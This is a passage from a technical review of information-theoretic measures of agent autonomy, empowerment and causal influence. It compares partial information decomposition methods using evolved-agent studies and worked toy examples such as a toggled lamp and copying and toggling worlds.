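Predictive information also changed without a change in performance. Candadai and Izquierdo let the second stimulus take any of nine values instead of two. The evolved networks still did the task without further training, but their predictive information during the first stimulus dropped sharply, because the first stimulus now carried much less information about the second.

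These results are strong evidence against using the total as a sign of adaptation, but the decomposition itself needs more careful interpretation. Candadai and Izquierdo used Williams and Beer's redundancy measure, the only one they knew of that guarantees nonnegative parts with this many variables, but it can treat equal amounts of different information as shared. Influence also ran in only one direction in each experiment. In a freely moving animal, the environment and the brain's activity shape each other, which brings back the ambiguity that *Autonomy* described. Candadai and Izquierdo leave that case to future work.

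### Agents that succeed in different ways

If several agents do a task equally well, a measure that varies among them must depend on something other than success. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, used this reasoning to compare a wide range of candidate measures of autonomy. The agents had tiny evolved brains with up to four hidden units between the sensors and motors. They had to follow a path on which symbols indicated left and right turns. In the easiest of three versions, each symbol always had the same meaning. In the other two, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so an agent could benefit from working them out and remembering them.

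Each version had 50 independent runs of evolution. Albantakis took one agent from the end of each run and analysed the 97 that completed every path:

| Turn symbols | Agents that completed every path | Hidden units in use, on average | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with fixed meanings | 50 of 50 | 1.9 | about 0 |
| Two, with changing meanings | 31 of 50 | 3.4 | about 1 bit |
| Four, with changing meanings | 16 of 50 | 3.4 | about 1 bit |

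The autonomy in the table is the measure from 2008, with the agent's last four sensor states in place of the environment's history. These agents contain no randomness, so the formula reduces to the uncertainty that remains about their internal and motor states given those four sensor states. The 1 bit with two changing symbols is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means left. With four symbols, none of the successful agents used both of the sensors needed to tell all four apart, and two used neither, which may explain why their autonomy was not above 1 bit.

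Albantakis points out that this bit might disappear if the calculation included more of the past, because the agent learned the meaning through its sensors. With a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. That would be a strange notion of autonomy, and she argues that memory should count towards autonomy because it frees an agent from its immediate surroundings. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, developed a way to calculate autonomy as the number of time steps approaches infinity. They combined it with partial information decomposition to follow agents during training in two worlds, one where the agent collected food and one where it had to imitate a sequence of actions.

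Within each version of the path task, the observed autonomy hardly varied between agents, so it reflects the task's requirements more than how an agent meets them. Causal autonomy, which is measured by intervening to set the sensors, varied considerably among agents that did the same task equally well. The correlation between the two measures was 0.70.

Another causal measure estimates how far an agent's hidden units, rather than its sensors, directly cause its movements. It also varied widely within each task and was almost unrelated to the other candidates, with a correlation of 0.00 with the causal autonomy measure and 0.17 with integrated information. An agent's hidden units can thus strongly determine each other while its sensors still directly cause most of what it does. Albantakis therefore separates three aspects of autonomy: whether a system determines its own states, whether it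 forms a unit distinct from its environment, and whether its actions come from within.

Because she compared only successful agents, her study can't show which measures rise with fitness. Results from other work are mixed. The mutual information between sensors and motors is a common measure of how complex an agent's behaviour is, but Albantakis notes that it can fall as fitness rises in tasks that require memory, because an agent that remembers reacts less directly to what it senses. Among her own agents, this mutual information had a correlation of −0.61 with observed autonomy.

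Integrated information has been more clearly linked to success in evolved agents. Langer and Ay cite simulations of agents in a maze, where it increased with fitness. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, which compared four tasks, agents that faced harder tasks with more need for memory tended to evolve more integrated brains, although extra sensors could reduce this effect. But integration is not necessary for success, even where memory helps. In all three versions of Albantakis's task, some agents that completed every path had no loops between their hidden units, so their integrated information was exactly 0.

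## How the measures relate to each other

Two quantities underlie most measures of an agent's influence. I(A;S′) is the number of bits that an action A provides about the next sensor state S′. I(A;S′|R) is the number it provides to someone who already knows the state of the world, R. If A and R are the two sources in a partial information decomposition and S′ is the target, then

I(A;S′) = Unq(A) + Red

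I(A;S′|R) = Unq(A) + Syn

The first equation is part of the decomposition's definition. To get the second, start with everything that A and R provide together and subtract what R provides alone, which is R's unique information and the redundancy. The difference between the two equations is

I(A;S′|R) − I(A;S′) = Syn − Red

As long as the action probabilities stay fixed, learning the state of the world therefore removes from an action's measured influence the information that the state already supplies, and adds the information that only the action and the state together supply. The change is +1 bit for the toggled lamp and −0.53 bits for the corridor robot that always follows its rule, whichever door the robot faces. Ay and Polani connected this difference in sign with their finding that imposing a variable can raise or lower an information flow.

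If the actions are independent of the world's state, the change can't be negative, so synergy is at least as large as redundancy. This is the usual situation with empowerment. Chen and Prokopenko call empowerment without a context "context-free", and they and Salge and colleagues point out that it differs from the average over known contexts. The two kinds of empowerment combine different parts:

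| Measure | Parts included | Probabilities used |
|---|---|---|
| I(A;S′) | unique + redundant | observed |
| I(A;S′\|R) | unique + synergistic | observed |
| Transfer entropy from A to S | unique + synergistic, with past readings in place of R | observed |
| Flow, nothing imposed | unique + redundant | A set at its usual frequencies |
| Flow, R imposed | unique + synergistic | R set, then A set at the frequencies that follow from R |
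| Context-free empowerment | unique + redundant | A set at the best frequencies |
| Contextual empowerment | unique + synergistic | A set at the best frequencies for each R |

Closed-loop empowerment also mixes unique and synergistic information because it maximises directed information, which James and colleagues describe as essentially a sum of transfer entropies.

### State-independent and state-dependent transfer

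*Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* splits transfer entropy from Y to X into a unique part and a synergistic part. The unique part, *state-independent transfer*, is the influence Y has regardless of X's state. The synergistic part, *state-dependent transfer*, is the influence Y has only in combination with X's present state. Delayed mutual information, the older measure, combines the unique part with redundant information, which X's past already supplies, and omits state-dependent transfer.

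In the paper's main example, Y is a fair coin flip at every step. If X is 0, its next state copies Y. If X is 1, its next state copies Y with probability 1 − d and takes the opposite value with probability d. At d = 1 this is the toggled lamp. The values in bits are:

| d | State-independent | State-dependent | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

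Transfer entropy is 1 bit at both ends, although Y influences X quite differently at each. Here the split does not depend on how redundancy is defined, because X's present state alone never provides information about its next state.

The distinction between state-independent and state-dependent transfer matters for control. A system is perfectly controllable if, from any state, some action is certain to bring it to any chosen state. The paper proves that a controller can achieve perfect control without observing the present state if and only if perfect control is possible with state-independent transfer alone. At d = 0 the controller can ignore X, but at d = 1 it has to observe whether the lamp is on before deciding whether to press the button. The theorem covers only perfect control, so it doesn't establish how useful a partial amount of either kind of transfer is.

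In Schreiber's recording of a patient with sleep apnoea, the paper found no clear state-independent transfer between heart and breath in either direction. The transfer entropy was therefore all state-dependent, while the delayed mutual information came entirely from shared information, so Schreiber had compared two quantities with nothing in common. The heart influenced breathing most when chest volume was low, less when it was high, and least in between.

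This result depends on Williams and Beer's redundancy measure. Harder and colleagues found a case where that measure makes all the transfer state-dependent, while their own measure makes it all state-independent. A panel of two lamps shows how this can happen. One lamp keeps its state, which is on or off with equal probability, and the other copies a switch that someone flips at random. The panel's past and the switch each provide 1 bit about the panel's next state. Williams and Beer's measure counts both as the same bit, as it did for the position sensors, so it treats the switch's whole influence as state-dependent. But the switch has the same effect whatever the panel shows, so Harder and colleagues' measure is clearly better here. Someone should repeat the heart and breath analysis with a second measure before relying on it.

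The identity also applies when both sources are outside the target. In Lizier and Prokopenko's analysis of rule 54, conditioning on a cell's right neighbour raised the transfer entropy from its left neighbour by 0.113 bits. Given the cell's past, the neighbours' synergy therefore exceeds their redundancy by that amount.

### Two one-bit worlds

Two very small worlds show how far the measures can disagree. In the *toggling world*, R is a hidden fair bit, the action A is a coin flip, and S′ is A XOR R. In the *copying world*, R is again a fair bit, but the agent always sets A equal to R, and S′ copies A. This is the corridor robot at a light-sensitive door that never makes mistakes. The values below are worked arithmetic, in bits, not experimental results:

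| | Toggling world | Copying world |
|---|---|---|
| I(A;S′), observed | 0 | 1 |
| I(A;S′\|R), observed | 1 | 0 |
| Parts of the observed information | 1 synergistic | 1 redundant |
| Flow from A to S′, nothing imposed | 0 | 1 |
| Flow from A to S′, R imposed | 1 | 0 |
| Context-free empowerment | 0 | 1 |
| Contextual empowerment, R known | 1 | 1 |
| Parts if coin flips set A | 1 synergistic | 1 unique to the action |

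The toggling world is the toggled lamp with its initial state, R, hidden. If earlier readings had shown R, the transfer entropy from action to sensor would also be 1 bit, but because R is hidden, it is 0.

In the copying world, A is a copy of R, so once R is known, A adds nothing to the prediction of S′ and I(A;S′|R) is 0. This rules out unique and synergistic information, leaving 1 bit of redundant information. The information flow with R imposed is also 0, because imposing R leaves the agent only one action. Empowerment doesn't depend on whether the agent copies R, so both kinds of empowerment are 1 bit.

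Suppose that S′ copies R instead of A, much as at the ordinary door. The observed data stay the same, and so does every decomposition of them, but the flow with nothing imposed and both kinds of empowerment fall to 0. A better definition of redundancy can't distinguish the two cases, because any definition would start from the same probabilities. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* likewise concludes that when two sources are synchronised, only interventions can establish which one drives the target.

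Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh's measure of morphological computation has the same weakness, and they reported results only for actions chosen at random. In the copying world, random actions make the redundant bit unique and reveal what the action does.

Contextual empowerment alone doesn't distinguish the two worlds. It is 1 bit in both, but the agent can choose its next reading without knowing R only in the copying world. In the toggling world, the next reading also depends on R, which the agent can't see. Comparing contextual with context-free empowerment separates the two worlds, but it generally gives only a net figure, in which redundancy offsets some of the synergy.

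### The parts of a capacity

It is difficult to decompose empowerment and report how much of it belongs to the agent alone. Empowerment is a capacity, which is a maximum over action distributions, while the parts depend on which distribution the agent uses.

Suppose a robot's button lights a lamp only if the power is on, which it is half the time. The lamp is then the AND of the button press and the power. If the robot doesn't know about the power, it does best to press two times in five, and its empowerment is 0.32 bits. If it does know, its empowerment is 1 bit with the power on and 0 with it off, an average of 0.5 bits. These are the parts under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, again as worked arithmetic:

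| How often the robot presses | Unique to the action | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two times in five | 0.085 | 0.236 | 0.400 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Half the time with the power on, never with it off | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0 |

The last two rows both achieve the contextual empowerment of 0.5 bits, because what the robot does when the power is off makes no difference. The whole half bit is synergistic if the robot presses regardless of the power, but unique to the action if it presses only when the power is on, because the lamp then lights exactly when the robot presses and the state of the power adds no information. The lamp and its wiring are the same in both rows, so how much of the empowerment is the robot's own also depends on how the robot presses.

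For the same reason, the gap between contextual and context-free empowerment doesn't always equal synergy minus redundancy. For this lamp, the gap is about 0.18 bits. Roughly 0.16 bits of that is synergy minus redundancy, calculated with the robot pressing two times in five. The rest comes from changing how often the robot presses depending on whether the power is on.

### Decomposing interventions

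One way around this difficulty is to fix the distribution by convention. Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, use effective information, or EI, which is the mutual information between cause and effect when an experimenter sets every value of the cause equally often. Their sources are a system X and its environment E, and the target is the system's next state X′. They define the system's *flexibility* as

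EI(X,E→X′) − EI(X→X′) − EI(E→X′)

Setting X and E separately makes them independent. Yang and colleagues prove from five axioms for redundancy that independent sources have none, so any part of the joint effect beyond the two separate effects must be synergy. With the action and R as the sources, the method gives 1 bit of synergy in the toggling world and 1 bit unique to the action in the copying world. Both results are correct, and neither depends on the agent's habits.

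The claim that redundancy vanishes is more doubtful. For an AND gate, the method gives 0.189 bits of synergy and no redundancy, whereas Bertschinger and colleagues' definition gives 0.5 and 0.311. It seems odd to deny the redundancy that comes from how the gate works. Yang and colleagues write that no known measure satisfies all of their axioms, but flexibility is useful even without those axioms. With independent inputs, flexibility equals I(X;X′|E) − I(X;X′), which is synergy minus redundancy. It is therefore how much knowing the environment adds to the system's measured influence, and the least synergy any nonnegative decomposition could assign.

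They tested flexibility on all 256 elementary cellular automata, the family that includes rule 54. The mutual information between a cell's successive states depended, sometimes strongly, on how they started the automaton, while flexibility depends only on the rule. They then turned to 63 published models of gene networks, in which each gene is either on or off. Among groups of three genes, feedback loops had the highest flexibility. Flexibility also correlated at 0.49 with a more direct measure of how the genes' steady states responded to changes in their environment. This is moderate support from simulations of the models, not from living cells. Because flexibility is calculated by setting all values equally often, it also gives full weight to combinations that a cell may never encounter.

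A follow-up, *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026), extends the method to any number of sources. It defines synergy as the joint effective information minus the sum of the separate amounts, and proves that synergy is never negative. The extension can distinguish the influence an agent has jointly with its surroundings from the influence that parts of the surroundings have jointly. In one example, a variable's next state is (X₁ AND X₂) XOR X₃, where X₁ is its present state. Of the 1 bit that determines the outcome, X₃ alone provides 0.189 bits, another 0.5 requires X₁ together with its surroundings, and the remaining 0.311 comes from X₂ and X₃ jointly.

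*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) decomposes the largest change in a target's average value that setting a source can cause, rather than information. For two sources, the redundant part is the smaller of their separate effects, and the other parts follow by subtraction, as in an ordinary decomposition. Like empowerment, this measure is a maximum, but it is taken over pairs of settings instead of distributions. It therefore avoids the ambiguity of the lamp with the unreliable power, though the result still depends on how the unset variables behave.

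An XOR gate whose inputs are each 1 with probability p shows this dependence. Setting both inputs can change the output's average by 1, while setting only one can change it by |1 − 2p|. At p = 0.5, a single input has no average effect, and all the influence is synergistic. At p = 0.1, the influence is 0.8 redundant and 0.2 synergistic, because each input is usually 0, so switching on either one usually switches on the output. Jansma found the same pattern in rule 90, a cellular automaton in which each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours. After a random start, controlling a cell requires setting both neighbours, but if the row starts with a single 1, setting one neighbour gives some control.

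Jansma argues that causal decompositions must start from interventions. He criticises a 2024 method by Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán that splits observed mutual information and calls the parts causal. The copying world supports his objection, since its data look the same whether the action determines the reading or does nothing.

Interventional methods can still give different results. In the copying world, Jansma's measure classifies all of the influence as redundant, because setting either R or A determines the reading. R has this effect only because the agent copies it. Yang and colleagues set both variables, which breaks that link, so they attribute the influence to the action alone. Jansma's measure is suited to steering the loop with its controller in place, while Yang and colleagues' method is suited to finding out what the action could do under any controller.

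The rule for redundancy is the weakest part of Jansma's method. He based it on minimum mutual information, and like that measure, it can never assign unique influence to both sources. In one of his examples, a molecule forms from either of two chemicals, or from both together. Without the joint reaction, doubling one chemical raises the molecule's concentration by 10/11, doubling the other raises it by 1/11, and doubling both raises it by 1. The effects add up, yet the formula gives 1/11 of redundancy and 1/11 of synergy. Jansma acknowledges that others have criticised the information version of this rule, and says that he deliberately kept the definition simple and that a different one could replace it.

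Jansma also tried the method on a small language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, adding pairs of words to 25 unfinished sentences. In "horribly bad" the two words were largely redundant, in "really bad" the effect was unique to "bad", and "not bad" had strong positive synergy. A reader would expect these results, so this is a fair check of the method on a system too complicated to work out by hand. The method is mostly impractical for larger problems, because the number of parts grows from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four. Jansma puts the practical limit at about five sources.
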